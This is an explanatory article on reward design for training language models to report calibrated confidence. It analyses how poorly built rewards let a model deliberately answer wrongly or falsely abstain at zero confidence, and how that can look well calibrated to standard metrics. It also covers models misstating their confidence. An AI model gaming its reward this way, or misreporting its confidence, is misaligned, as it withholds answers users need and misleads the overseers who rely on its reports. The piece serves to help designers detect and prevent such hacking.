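# Reward hacking when the reward depends on whether the answer is correct

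## What a correctness-dependent reward is and how it can be exploited

A correctness-dependent reward scores an AI model during training with one formula when the model's answer is correct and a different formula when it is wrong. Developers use such rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a number for each one, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. These models are language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. Developers usually want more from them than correct answers, and may also want them to say honestly how sure they are, decline questions they cannot answer, or keep their reasoning short.

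Some of these rewards can be exploited because they score an answer that is sure to be wrong, reported with zero confidence, higher than an uncertain attempt. Training then pushes the model towards giving wrong answers. On a question it had a fair chance of getting right, the model writes "Unknown" or something meaningless and accurately reports zero confidence in that answer. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*.

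### The training loop

Training of this kind needs questions whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with a known result. The model writes several answers to each question, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. A grader (a program, a reference answer or a second model) marks each answer correct or wrong, and a formula turns the mark into a reward. An update then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the better-scoring answers more likely, and training moves on to other questions.

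In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, for instance, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from different paragraphs. Their grader accepted an answer only if it matched the reference answer exactly. They updated the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. If the model writes eight answers, three of them correct, and the reward is 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, the average reward is 0.375. The simplest version of the method subtracts this average from each reward, so each correct answer gets a push of +0.625 and each wrong one a push of −0.375.

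The training update depends only on the rewards, so it reinforces a lucky guess as strongly as a careful derivation that reaches the same final answer.

### Why designers go beyond 1 and 0

A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one raises accuracy. In an experiment by Damani and colleagues, it raised a model's accuracy on HotpotQA from 39.7 to 63.0 per cent. Its weakness is that a wrong answer scores no lower than abstaining, which means declining to answer with a phrase like "I don't know". A model with a one in twenty chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.05 by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so it does best to guess every time. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares such models to students facing hard exam questions.

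The 1-or-0 reward also does not depend on the model's confidence. Developers can ask a model to report its stated confidence, c, which is the probability it assigns to its answer being correct. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct at that confidence, so about 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are correct. *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* (MIT News, 2026) gives the example of a model that reports 95 per cent confidence but is right half the time, which leaves users with no signal that they should seek a second opinion.

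The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, where zero is a perfect score. The evaluator sorts answers into bins by stated confidence (commonly ten), takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. After training with the 1-or-0 reward, the model of Damani and colleagues had an error of 0.37 on HotpotQA and an accuracy of 63.0 per cent. These add up to 1, which is roughly what would happen if a model claimed near-certainty on every question. The error had been higher before training, at 0.53, but it fell because the model got more answers right, and there is no sign that the model became less confident. On question sets outside its training, the error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

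Researchers are therefore interested in rewards that take account of confidence or set a separate amount for abstaining. For example, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) adds an adjustable reward for "I don't know" to the 1-or-0 reward.

### Two formulas and two probabilities

Tan and colleagues write a confidence reward as a pair of functions of the model's confidence, c. The model receives f(c) if its answer is correct and g(c) if it is wrong. The 1-or-0 reward is the special case in which f(c) = 1 and g(c) = 0 for every c.

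The other quantity that matters is the success probability, p, the chance that the answer the model gives is correct. This needs a word of explanation, because once the model has written its answer, that answer simply is right or wrong. Damani and colleagues point out that a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain about it. One can think of p as the share the model would get right across many questions on which it was in the same position. On average, then, the model earns

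p · f(c) + (1 − p) · g(c).

Training tends to raise this number. A model can raise it by reporting a different confidence, which changes c, or by giving a different answer, which changes p. Designers of confidence rewards usually have the first in mind, and they hope that p will only go up. But a model can also lower p, even to zero, by giving an answer it can identify as wrong.

Reward hacking means raising the reward through behaviour the designer did not want, by exploiting a gap between what the reward measures and what the designer wanted. The form it takes depends on the reward formula. For the plain 1-or-0 reward, *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures, without claiming causal proof, that models learn to guess an answer and verify it instead of deriving it, since this is always better than giving up. A badly designed confidence reward can instead make giving up the better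 policy.

### The simplest exploit

Take a reward that consists only of the negative squared error of the confidence:

f(c) = −(1 − c)² for a correct answer, g(c) = −c² for a wrong one.

Forecasters know the squared error as the Brier score. As a test of honesty about a fixed answer it works well. A model whose answer has p = 0.6, and which reports 0.6, earns

0.6 × (−0.16) + 0.4 × (−0.36) = −0.24

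on average. If it claims 0.95 instead, the average drops to about −0.36. Reporting the true probability earns the most, which makes this a proper scoring rule.

If the model instead writes nonsense and reports a confidence of 0, the answer is wrong and the reward is −0² = 0. This is the maximum, since neither formula ever goes above 0. The nonsense scores 0.24 more than the honest attempt, and a model can produce it on every question in the dataset without knowing anything.

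The reward can also penalize a model for becoming more accurate. An honest attempt with probability p of being correct earns −p(1 − p) on average, so a model that improves from p = 0.1 to p = 0.5 lowers its average reward from −0.09 to −0.25. An honest attempt earns as much as gibberish only if it is certain to be right.

The training update reinforces answers that score above the average for their group. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question. Seven are real attempts at confidence 0.6, of which four are right and three wrong, and the eighth is nonsense at confidence 0. The correct attempts receive −0.16 each, the wrong ones −0.36, and the nonsense 0, for an average of −0.215. Each correct answer is 0.055 above that average and the nonsense is 0.215 above it, so the update reinforces the nonsense about four times as strongly and will probably make it more common.

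A model can do all of this without a plan or intention. When researchers say a model answers wrongly "on purpose", the safe reading is that training has made a wrong answer likely where the model could have given a better one.

Researchers have trained models on calibration alone, although this reward would be an odd choice if accuracy were the main goal. Damani and colleagues warned that larger models trained this way might learn to give deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) describes a similar concern about a different confidence reward, which a model might maximise by settling on one uniform but incorrect answer, and adds a separate reward for accuracy to prevent this. Damani and colleagues added 1 point to the squared-error formula for a correct answer. At p = 0.6, an honest attempt then earns 0.36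 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence still earns 0. Whether an added point is enough has to be calculated, because it depends on the size of the incentive it must outweigh.

### Three kinds of misreport

A model trained on such a reward can mislead its users in three ways, and the usual measurements reliably detect only one of them. It would therefore be a mistake to treat them all as "dishonest confidence".

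A model can give its best answer but overstate its confidence in it, for example by claiming 0.95 when the answer's probability of being correct is p = 0.6. Calibration measures are designed to detect this, and do so given enough answers.

A model can give a deliberately wrong answer and report its confidence in that answer accurately. Suppose it could have given an answer with a 0.6 probability of being correct, but instead gives nonsense and reports a confidence of 0. The reported confidence is accurate, but the answer misleadingly suggests that the model knows nothing about the question. Calibration measures look excellent in this case. When Tan and colleagues trained a small model on the pure squared-error reward, using their own modified HotpotQA, its accuracy was 0.0000 and its calibration error was 0.005. Even that error is an artefact, because the lowest confidence their set-up could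 record was about 0.005. The same model trained with the 1-or-0 reward had an accuracy of 0.42 and a calibration error of 0.55, so choosing between the two on calibration error would favour the one that never answers correctly.

A model gives a **false "I don't know"** when it has an answer worth giving but declines to give it. If the reward sets a separate amount for abstaining, neither f nor g determines what the model earns, and calibration figures computed only on the questions it answered will not reflect the answers it withheld. If the grader has no category for abstention, "Unknown" counts as a wrong answer and earns g(c), so a model that writes it with confidence 0 is using the exploit from the previous section, worded as an abstention. Tan and colleagues' grader worked this way, and when their models gave up, they mostly did so by abstaining.

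The designer partly decides what counts as false here. In the modified HotpotQA, the researchers had removed some of the paragraphs that the questions depend on, and in such a case "not enough information" may be the answer a user would want. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should say so with full confidence or guess with a confidence near 0. Still, some of the abstentions in their runs look like withheld guesses. In an example they picked by hand, from training with a reward that weights the squared error too heavily, the model answered one question eight times. Six answers were "Unknown" or an equivalent, at confidence 0, and the other two were "Hog", at 60 and 70 per cent.

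In selective hacking, a model gives up on some questions, usually the hard ones, and keeps answering the rest. This is easier to overlook than total hacking, which occurs under the pure squared-error reward and makes accuracy collapse. A model that hacks selectively appears cautious, well calibrated, and somewhat weak on difficult questions.

### The order of checks

The exploit follows from the formulas, so a designer can find much of it on paper before any training. The order of the checks matters because the later ones rely on the results of the earlier ones.

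1. *The report.* Hold the answer fixed and find the stated confidence that earns the most on average. It should equal p. If it does not, even a model that always gives its best answer will learn to misstate its confidence.
2. *The answer.* Now let p vary, down to zero, and see whether a lower success probability ever earns more. The squared-error reward passes the first check and fails this one.
3. *Abstention.* If "I don't know" has its own reward, compare that amount with the most the model could earn by answering, at each level of p.
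4. *Other rewarded behaviour.* Many rewards include further terms, for length, say, or for showing that the model checked its own work. A bonus that correct and wrong answers collect alike leaves the comparison between them where it was. One that depends on the mark changes f or g, and the designer has to go back to the second check with the new formulas.
5. *The grader.* Everything so far assumes that the marks are right. If the grader sometimes accepts a wrong answer or rejects a correct one, the model is learning to predict the grader's mark, and p has to be redefined accordingly.
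6. *The training run.* The formulas show which behaviour earns the most, and a particular run may never find it. One of the exploitable rewards that Tan and colleagues tested did no visible damage to the accuracy of one of their models, though it badly hurt another. So a designer also has to watch the run itself, with accuracy split by difficulty and a look at what the model writes when it reports a confidence of 0.

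## Testing whether the stated confidence will be honest

In the first check, the answer stays fixed, and the honest report, c = p, must earn the highest average reward. This must hold for every p between 0 and 1, because a training set contains questions of every difficulty and the designer does not know p for any of them.

### Deriving the condition

Write E(c, p) for the expected reward, p · f(c) + (1 − p) · g(c). The derivatives f′(c) and g′(c) measure how fast each formula changes as the stated confidence rises slightly. With p fixed, the expected reward therefore changes at the rate

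p · f′(c) + (1 − p) · g′(c).

At the best report this rate is zero, since otherwise a slightly higher or lower confidence would earn more. The designer wants the best report to be c = p, which requires

p · f′(p) + (1 − p) · g′(p) = 0

for every p. Moving the second term to the right-hand side and dividing by p(p − 1) gives f′(p)/(p − 1) = g′(p)/p. This holds at every point between 0 and 1, so the letter makes no difference, and the condition is usually written with c:

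f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c.

Stating slightly more confidence brings a small gain if the answer is correct and a small loss if it is wrong. When the stated confidence is honest, the two must cancel on average. Answers with p = 0.8 are correct four times as often as they are wrong, so at c = 0.8 the loss must be four times the gain. At c = 0.5, the gain and loss must be equal.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the rate of change is also zero at the bottom of a valley. Tan and colleagues call the common ratio h(c) and use its sign to tell the two cases apart. Replacing f′(c) with (c − 1)h(c) and g′(c) with c · h(c) reduces the rate of change to

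(c − p) · h(c).

If h is negative everywhere, the derivative of the expected reward is positive when c is below p and negative when c is above it, so the expected reward is highest at c = p. If h is zero everywhere, as with the 1-or-0 reward, every report earns the same expected reward, so honesty has no advantage. If h is positive everywhere, an honest report earns the lowest expected reward. For example, the reward f(c) = (1 − c)², g(c) = c², which is the squared error with its sign accidentally flipped, satisfies the ratio condition with h = 2. At p = 0.7, an honest report earns an expected reward of 0.21, while a report of 0 earns 0.7.

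So the common ratio must exist and never be positive. This means that as confidence rises, f can never fall and g can never rise. As a quick first check, if a wrong answer ever earns more at a higher stated confidence, the reward fails and no further algebra is needed.

The derivation assumes smooth formulas. For a reward with steps or cut-offs, a designer can compute E(c, p) on a grid, say for every p and c from 0.01 to 0.99, and look up the best c for each p.

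Little of this is new. Brier proposed the squared error in 1950 for checking probability forecasts. Tan and colleagues credit Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) with a closely related version of the ratio condition and Schervish (1989) with generalising it. Schervish's work also covers the quick screen for formulas that jump. Tan and colleagues cite Savage (1971) for other ways of writing the same family of rules, and Gneiting and Raftery (2007) among those who characterised the family fully.

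### A rule that looks fair and fails

Consider a reward equal to the stated confidence if the answer is correct, and to one minus the stated confidence if it is wrong:

f(c) = c, g(c) = 1 − c.

It passes the quick screen, since confidence pays when the answer is right and costs when it is wrong. But the gain and the loss from one more point of confidence are always equal, and that is appropriate only at c = 0.5. The expected reward is

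p · c + (1 − p)(1 − c) = (1 − p) + c(2p − 1),

which is a straight line in c. If p is above 0.5 the line slopes upwards and the best report is 1. If p is below 0.5 it slopes downwards and the best report is 0. A model with p = 0.7 earns 0.58 by reporting 0.7 and 0.70 by claiming certainty. Training on this reward would push it towards saying either "certainly right" or "certainly wrong", with nothing in between.

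The reward is one minus the absolute distance between the stated confidence and the mark, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The median of the mark minimises expected absolute distance, so a model with a 0.7 probability of being correct should report a confidence of 1. The mean minimises expected squared distance, so under squared error the same model should report 0.7. A designer who replaces squared error with absolute error because it seems simpler therefore changes what the model should report.

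*ConfClip* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a reward of this shape, giving +s for a correct answer and −s for a wrong one. The expected reward is s(2p − 1), again a straight line in s. Here s was the typical probability the model gave to each piece of text in its response. The paper aimed to give finer feedback on reasoning and made no claim about calibration. It normally kept s between 0.8 and 1 when computing the reward. Without that limit, the model produced only wrong answers after a few steps, and its final s was several orders of magnitude lower.

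Zhang and colleagues blame the way the update compares answers within a group. When nearly all answers to a hard question are wrong, the less confident wrong ones score above the group's average, and the update reinforces them. This explanation seems right but incomplete, because even without the comparison, the formula gives a higher reward for a lower s whenever p is below 0.5. The case is only partly comparable to stated confidence, because a model lowers s by writing less predictable text.

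### The squared-error and logarithmic rules at p = 0.7

The derivatives of the squared-error rule are 2(1 − c) for a correct answer and −2c for a wrong one, and dividing them by c − 1 and by c gives −2 both times. The rule passes. At p = 0.7 the rate of change is

0.7 × 2(1 − c) − 0.3 × 2c = 1.4 − 2c,

which is zero at c = 0.7.

The logarithmic rule sets the reward to the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, so f(c) = ln c and g(c) = ln(1 − c). Both ratios equal 1/(c(c − 1)), which is negative for every c between 0 and 1. At p = 0.7, the rate of change of the expected reward is 0.7/c − 0.3/(1 − c). It is zero when 0.7(1 − c) = 0.3c, which again gives c = 0.7.

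Expected rewards at p = 0.7 for four possible reports:

| Stated confidence | Linear rule | Squared-error rule | Logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | −0.250 | −0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.580 | −0.210 | −0.611 |
| 0.90 | 0.660 | −0.250 | −0.765 |
| 0.99 | 0.696 | −0.294 | −1.389 |

The linear column keeps rising, while the other two peak at the honest report and fall away from it at different rates. Under the squared-error rule, the worst possible reward is −1, for a wrong answer at full confidence. The logarithmic rule has no lower limit, and a wrong answer at c = 1 would receive a reward of negative infinity.

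Damani and colleagues list a third proper rule, the spherical score. As a reward, it divides the amounts from the failed linear rule, c and 1 − c, by √(c² + (1 − c)²), which is enough to make honest reporting the best strategy. At p = 0.7, the expected reward is 0.762 for the honest report, 0.729 for a report of 0.9 and 0.700 for a claim of certainty.

### Changing a rule without breaking it

Designers rarely use a textbook rule unaltered, but some changes don't affect which report is best. Multiplying f and g by the same positive number is safe. So is adding a constant to either formula, even a different one to each, because a constant has no slope. The extra point for a correct answer in Damani and colleagues' reward is such a constant, so it doesn't affect the honesty of the report, though it may affect the choice of answer.

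The sum of two proper rules is also proper, because their ratios h add up. *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) used such a sum to train a model that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of options, though as a supervised training loss and not as a reinforcement-learning reward. The sum combined the logarithmic rule, which penalizes confident errors heavily, with the squared error, whose penalty is bounded.

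A bonus for correct answers that grows with stated confidence rewards overstating it. Suppose a designer adds c to the squared-error reward when the answer is correct, to encourage confident correctness. The expected reward then changes with c at a rate of 3p − 2c, so the best report is 1.5 times p, up to a maximum of 1. A model with p = 0.4 maximizes its expected reward by reporting 0.6, and any model with p above two thirds does so by reporting certainty.

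The ratio condition also provides the remedy. Once the designer has chosen f, it fixes the slope of g at every point, and g follows up to a constant. For f(c) = c, the matching formula is

g(c) = c + ln(1 − c).

This is far harsher than the 1 − c of the linear rule. A wrong answer at 90 per cent confidence scores about −1.40, compared with 0.10 under the linear rule. Tan and colleagues credit Sean Wu and colleagues (2026) with the pair. They call it the Brier-log hybrid because it behaves like half the squared-error rule at low confidence and like the logarithmic rule at confidence near 1.

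### The cost of overstating and understating

A proper scoring rule gives the honest report the highest expected reward, but properness doesn't determine how much a model loses by misreporting its confidence, or whether it loses more by overstating or understating it. Tan and colleagues define the miscalibration penalty as the expected reward of the honest report, p, minus that of the report actually made, c, or E(p, p) − E(c, p). For the squared-error rule, this penalty is (p − c)², so overstating or understating confidence by 0.2 lowers the expected reward by 0.04.

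Other proper rules penalize overstating and understating confidence unequally, depending on how the ratio h varies with c. The expected reward changes at the rate (c − p)h(c), so it falls steeply as c moves away from p wherever h is far below zero. For the squared-error rule, h is −2 for every c. For the hybrid, h is 1/(c − 1), whose magnitude grows without limit as c approaches 1, so overstating loses more reward than understating by the same amount. The logarithmic rule is steep near both 0 and 1, so overstating loses more reward when p = 0.7, and understating loses more when p = 0.3.

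Tan and colleagues arranged eight rewards on a spectrum from overconfident to underconfident. The 1-or-0 reward, which has no penalty, is at the overconfident end. Next are three rewards from the Overconfidence-k family, which penalize understating confidence more than overstating it. The squared-error rule with 1 point added for a correct answer is in the middle. It is followed by two rewards from the mirror-image family, Underconfidence-k, and then the hybrid. A larger k puts a reward closer to its end of the spectrum. They scaled all eight so that a fully confident correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0.

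The two cost columns below apply the formulas to an answer with p = 0.7. The other columns show average stated confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, which Tan and colleagues measured after training. Positive numbers mean overconfidence. The models are Qwen 2.5 (3 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (4 billion). BigMath is a set of maths problems.

| Reward | Cost of stating 0.5 | Cost of stating 0.9 | Qwen 2.5, BigMath | Qwen 2.5, modified HotpotQA | Qwen 3, modified HotpotQA |
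|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-or-0 | 0 | 0 | 31.7 | 54.7 | 37.7 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 18.3 | 22.9 | 33.3 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.024 | 0.018 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 21.0 |
| Overconfidence-1 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 1.5 | 11.5 | 14.0 |
| Squared error plus 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 15.2 |
| Underconfidence-1 | 0.046 | 0.056 | 1.9 | 7.8 | 14.0 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.049 | 0.081 | −4.2 | 5.7 | 16.3 |
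| Brier-log hybrid | 0.047 | 0.130 | 0.5 | 4.6 | 17.7 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that rewards nearer the overconfident end tend to leave models more overconfident. They report a similar trend for a third model, Gemma 4 E2B, which they trained only on the modified HotpotQA. They name one exception, Qwen 3 on a set of harder maths problems called DeepMath-103K, and attribute the irregular results there to a high rate of badly formatted answers.

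The results support a more limited reading. Nearly all of the improvement comes in the first few rows, where the penalty rises from nothing to a substantial level. From Overconfidence-1 onwards, the results are largely out of order, and on the modified HotpotQA Qwen 3 was more overconfident with the hybrid than with the symmetric rule. Moving along the spectrum also increases the penalty for overstating confidence both in absolute terms and relative to the penalty for understating it. Overconfidence-1000 barely penalises any misreport, which may explain its results better than its asymmetry does. So for a designer, having a penalty of reasonable size looks more important than fine-tuning its asymmetry.

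It is also somewhat unclear why the asymmetry should matter. A model that is unsure of its probability of success, p, does best under any proper rule to report the average of the values it considers possible, because the expected reward is linear in p. Uncertainty about p therefore cannot by itself create the incentive that Tan and colleagues suggest, which is to lean towards the error with the smaller penalty. Leaning can raise the expected reward when the model cannot control its report precisely. Suppose p = 0.7 and the stated figure is equally likely to land 0.2 above or 0.2 below the model's target. The best target is still 0.7 under the squared-error rule, but it is 0.6 under the hybrid. Small models that are still learning to put numbers on their confidence may well lack precise control over their reports.

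An average error near zero can also hide large errors that cancel out. With the squared error plus 1, Qwen 2.5 was overconfident by only 2.4 points across all of BigMath, but it was underconfident by 9.2 points on the easy third of the problems and overconfident by 19.3 on the hard third. The reward makes an honest report optimal for each question separately, but the model had apparently not learned to tell easy problems from hard ones well enough to give such a report.

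The update method can also bias the stated confidence, even when the reward is proper. Standard Group Relative Policy Optimization divides each group's rewards by their spread, so training no longer maximises the plain average reward, as the test assumes. Tan and colleagues removed this step because Bereket and Leskovec (2025) had found that it biases confidence. Before relying on the test, it is worth checking that the training code omits this step too.

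### Confidence in whole percentages

Models usually write their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, so they often cannot report p exactly. Under a proper rule, the expected reward rises as the reported confidence increases to p and falls after it. Tan and colleagues prove that either the nearest permitted value below p or the nearest one above it is therefore always an optimal report. With whole percentages, the rounding error is at most about one percentage point.

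On a coarser scale, the choice between the permitted values just above and below p can matter, and the nearer one does not always earn the higher expected reward. Suppose p = 0.72 and those values are 0.5 and 0.9. The squared-error rule favours 0.9 because it is closer. The hybrid favours 0.5 because it penalises overstatement more. A designer who offers the model five verbal levels from "very unlikely" to "very likely" should therefore work out which level earns the highest expected reward at each p.

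Under any rule that contains a logarithm, a wrong answer given with 100 per cent confidence would have an infinite penalty. Tan and colleagues avoid this by adding 0.5 to the model's number and dividing by 101, so that 0 becomes about 0.005 and 100 becomes about 0.995. The worst reward under the logarithmic rule is then about −5.3.

The designer also has to decide how to score an answer when the model gives no valid confidence. If there were no penalty for this, the model could score higher by leaving the confidence out than by reporting it honestly. Tan and colleagues prevent this by assigning the confidence value that scores worst for that answer, so a wrong answer without a valid confidence is scored as if the model had claimed 100 per cent.

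### The answer stays fixed throughout

All of these results concern the confidence a model could report for a single answer. We cannot use them to predict which answer the model will choose, because the test uses only the slopes of f and g. Adding 1 or 100 points to the reward for every correct answer leaves those slopes unchanged, but it can determine whether a serious attempt earns more reward than a deliberate failure.

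## Testing whether a deliberately wrong answer can pay

In the second check, the model chooses both its answer and its report, and the designer needs to know whether a lower p ever yields a higher reward.

### The best payoff at each success probability

Suppose the reward has passed the first check. A model whose answer has success probability p then earns the most by reporting c = p, which gives it the best payoff

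V(p) = p · f(p) + (1 − p) · g(p).

Differentiating gives

V′(p) = f(p) − g(p) + [p · f′(p) + (1 − p) · g′(p)].

The first check requires the expression in square brackets to be zero, so

V′(p) = f(p) − g(p).

If p rises slightly, a few answers that would have been wrong become correct, and each earns f instead of g. The best report also moves slightly, but this barely changes the expected reward, which is flat around its maximum.

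Under a proper rule, f never falls and g never rises as confidence increases, so the gap f − g never shrinks. If the gap is zero or positive at the lowest confidence, it stays that way all the way up. V therefore never falls exactly when

f(c) ≥ g(c) as c approaches 0.

At the lowest confidence, the reward for a correct answer must be at least as high as the reward for a wrong one. The pure squared-error reward fails this test because, at zero confidence, it gives −1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

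Tan and colleagues prove this as a theorem and call a reward that passes both checks non-hackable. They generalise a result of Damani and colleagues, who added a fixed bonus for correct answers to a proper scoring rule. The bonus must be at least as large as the biggest amount by which the scoring rule alone favours a wrong answer over a correct one at the same confidence. This condition is right, but the proof in the appendix has two slips. The formula for the highest reward adds a term it should subtract, and the last line of the derivative omits the bonus and flips the sign of the remaining difference.

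Tan and colleagues let the bonus vary with confidence. This is a smaller extension than it sounds, because subtracting a constant from f leaves a proper rule proper, so any proper reward can be written as a fixed bonus plus a proper rule. Their other addition, that a designer only has to compare f and g at one end of the confidence scale, is more useful.

For a reward with steps, or one that failed the first check, V(p) is the largest value of E(c, p) over all the reports the model can make. A designer can compute V on a grid and look for any p at which it is lower than at p = 0. The linear rule from the previous section, f(c) = c and g(c) = 1 − c, fails this test too. For that rule, V(p) is the larger of p and 1 − p, so an answer that is certain to be wrong can get an expected reward of 1, while an answer with a 50% chance of being correct can get only 0.5.

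Flat stretches of V are also worth checking for, because the model loses nothing there by giving up. The reward of +s or −s that Zhang and colleagues used has such a stretch below p = 0.5 if s can go down to zero, because the best payoff there is 0 however good the answer is. Their lower limit of 0.8 on s changes the best payoff there to 0.8(2p − 1), which rises with p. This may partly explain why the limit prevented the collapse.

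### Correctness plus a multiple of the squared error

Take a reward of 1 point for a correct answer, minus k times the squared error of the confidence:

f(c) = 1 − k(1 − c)², g(c) = −kc².

At c = 0, a correct answer earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so the reward passes if k is at most 1. The best payoff is

V(p) = p − k · p(1 − p).

For k = 1, the reward that Damani and colleagues proposed, this simplifies to p², which increases with p from 0 to 1. For k = 2 it is 2p² − p, which falls from 0 to −0.125 at p = 0.25 and returns to 0 at p = 0.5. A model with a success probability below 0.5 therefore earns more by writing nonsense with zero confidence than by making an honest attempt.

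Below p = 0.25, the reward penalises small improvements. If a model raises its success probability from 0.1 to 0.2, its highest expected reward falls from −0.08 to −0.12. This happens because a correct answer can get a lower reward than a wrong one when the stated confidence is low. At a stated confidence of 0.1, a correct answer gets −0.62 and a wrong one −0.02, so training on attempts with honestly reported low confidence reinforces the wrong answers.

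Two thresholds are easy to confuse here. The turning point, p = (k − 1)/2k, is where V stops falling. The break-even point, p = (k − 1)/k, is twice as high and is where V returns to its value when failure is certain. Tan and colleagues describe the k = 2 reward as non-hackable between 0.25 and 1, meaning that V rises throughout that range. But at p = 0.4 a model still does better by giving up, because that lowers p to 0, which is outside the range. A designer therefore needs the break-even point to predict which questions a model has an incentive to abandon.

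Suppose a training set has ten questions, and the model's best answers have a success probability of 0.4 on five of them and 0.7 on the other five. With k = 2, the honest policy's expected reward is −0.08 on each hard question and 0.28 on each easy one, so its mean reward is 0.10 and its expected accuracy is 55 per cent. If the model gives up on the five hard questions, its reward on those is 0, the mean reward rises to 0.14, and expected accuracy falls to 35 per cent. Its stated confidence is perfectly calibrated in both cases. Accuracy on the questions it still attempts is 70 per cent, so someone who left out the zero-confidence answers could mistake the change for an improvement.

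With k = 1, the honest policy gets a mean reward of 0.325 and the selective one 0.245, so halving the weight on the squared error reverses which policy scores higher.

### Why giving up is all or nothing

The reward doesn't favour a model that makes a real attempt at a hard question half the time and writes nonsense the other half. Take k = 2 and p = 0.4. If the model reports 0.2 every time, which is accurate on average, it earns V(0.2) = −0.12. If it reports 0.4 for the real attempts and 0 for the nonsense, it earns the average of −0.08 and 0, which is −0.04. Giving up every time earns 0, which is more than either.

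The general reason is that V is convex. Its slope, f − g, never decreases, so between any two points the curve never rises above the straight line joining them. A model that mixes attempts with nonsense, and reports each accurately, earns an amount on the straight line between V(0) and V(p). The highest point on that line is at one end, so the model earns most by always attempting the question if V(p) is above V(0) and never attempting it if V(p) is below. Tan and colleagues demonstrate the exploit using a mixture with a single blended report. This proves that a falling V can be exploited, but it understates how much the model can gain.

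The same reasoning applies when the model has several candidate answers. A convex curve reaches its maximum over any range at one of the ends, so the best choice is either the answer most likely to be correct or the one least likely to be.

How much the model can gain also depends on how likely its worst available answer is to be correct. On an open-ended question, it can always write gibberish. On a true-or-false question where it has to pick one of the two options, its worst answer is the less likely option, which is correct with probability 1 − p. Under the pure squared-error reward, V(p) and V(1 − p) are equal, so the model gains nothing by deliberately picking that option. The incentive to answer wrongly returns if the grader marks any response other than the two options as wrong without a further penalty.

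The analysis so far locates the maximum reward, but training moves in small steps, and with k = 2 those steps can lead toward correct answers or toward nonsense. At p = 0.4 and an honest report of 0.4, a correct attempt scores 0.28, nonsense 0, and a wrong attempt −0.32. Because correct attempts score best, the model may learn to produce more of them and pass the break-even point before it settles on nonsense. If the question is beyond its ability, correct attempts are mostly luck and the model can learn little from them. Nonsense then has a small but steady advantage over the average attempt.

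### The logarithmic rule

Now take 1 point for a correct answer plus the logarithmic rule, so that f(c) = 1 + ln c and g(c) = ln(1 − c). The best payoff is

V(p) = p + p · ln p + (1 − p) · ln(1 − p).

With the logarithmic reward, the expected payoff has a slope of 1 + ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. The slope is negative below p = 0.269, and the payoff returns to zero at about p = 0.648. A model therefore has an incentive to give a deliberately wrong answer whenever its chance of being correct is below about 65 per cent. This is worse than the squared-error reward with k = 2, even though the logarithmic term has a weight of only 1.

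A larger bonus reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. The break-even point falls to about 0.31 with a bonus of 2 and to about 0.018 with a bonus of 5. But ln c goes to minus infinity as c approaches 0, so a correct answer with low enough confidence earns less than a wrong one for any bonus.

Damani and colleagues tested this prediction with a toy task. The model saw between zero and five draws from a lottery with five possible outcomes and unknown odds. It had to predict the next draw, but could answer −1 with zero confidence if it was very unsure. If all possible odds are equally likely, the best guess has only a 0.6 probability of being correct even after five identical draws, so every question in the task is below the break-even point. The model trained with the logarithmic rule answered −1 almost every time, while a model trained with the squared error and k = 1 kept guessing.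 The same logarithmic reward caused no such collapse on HotpotQA, where many questions must also have been below the break-even point. A designer can therefore use the calculation to identify the incentive, but not to predict whether a training run will follow it.

The table gives the highest expected reward at three success probabilities. Under every reward listed, an answer that is certain to be wrong scores 0 when reported with zero confidence (very slightly less on the clipped scale), so a negative entry means that deliberately answering wrong scores higher than trying.

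| Reward | p = 0.1 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.7 | Giving up pays below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-or-0 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.700 | never |
| Squared error alone | −0.090 | −0.240 | −0.210 | 1 |
| Correctness, squared error with k = 2 | −0.080 | −0.080 | 0.280 | 0.5 |
| Correctness, squared error with k = 1 | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.490 | never |
| Logarithmic rule alone | −0.325 | −0.673 | −0.611 | 1 |
| Correctness, logarithmic rule | −0.225 | −0.273 | 0.089 | 0.648 |
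| Correctness, logarithmic rule with weight 0.188, clipped | 0.039 | 0.273 | 0.585 | never |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.005 | 0.094 | 0.339 | never |

### Repairing the formula

The simplest fix is to increase the bonus for correct answers. Adding a constant to f raises V by that constant times p and leaves the honest report optimal. For squared error with weight k, the bonus must be at least k. Reducing the weight of the calibration term has the same effect, since only the ratio of the bonus to that weight matters.

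The smallest sufficient bonus may not be the best choice, because although it never rewards deliberate failure, it gives little encouragement to improve on the hardest questions. With V(p) = p², raising the success probability from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03 to the best expected reward, compared with 0.10 under the 1-or-0 reward. A bonus of 1.5 increases that gain to 0.08, but calibration then makes up a smaller part of the total reward, so the differences that train the model to report its confidence accurately may be harder to detect.

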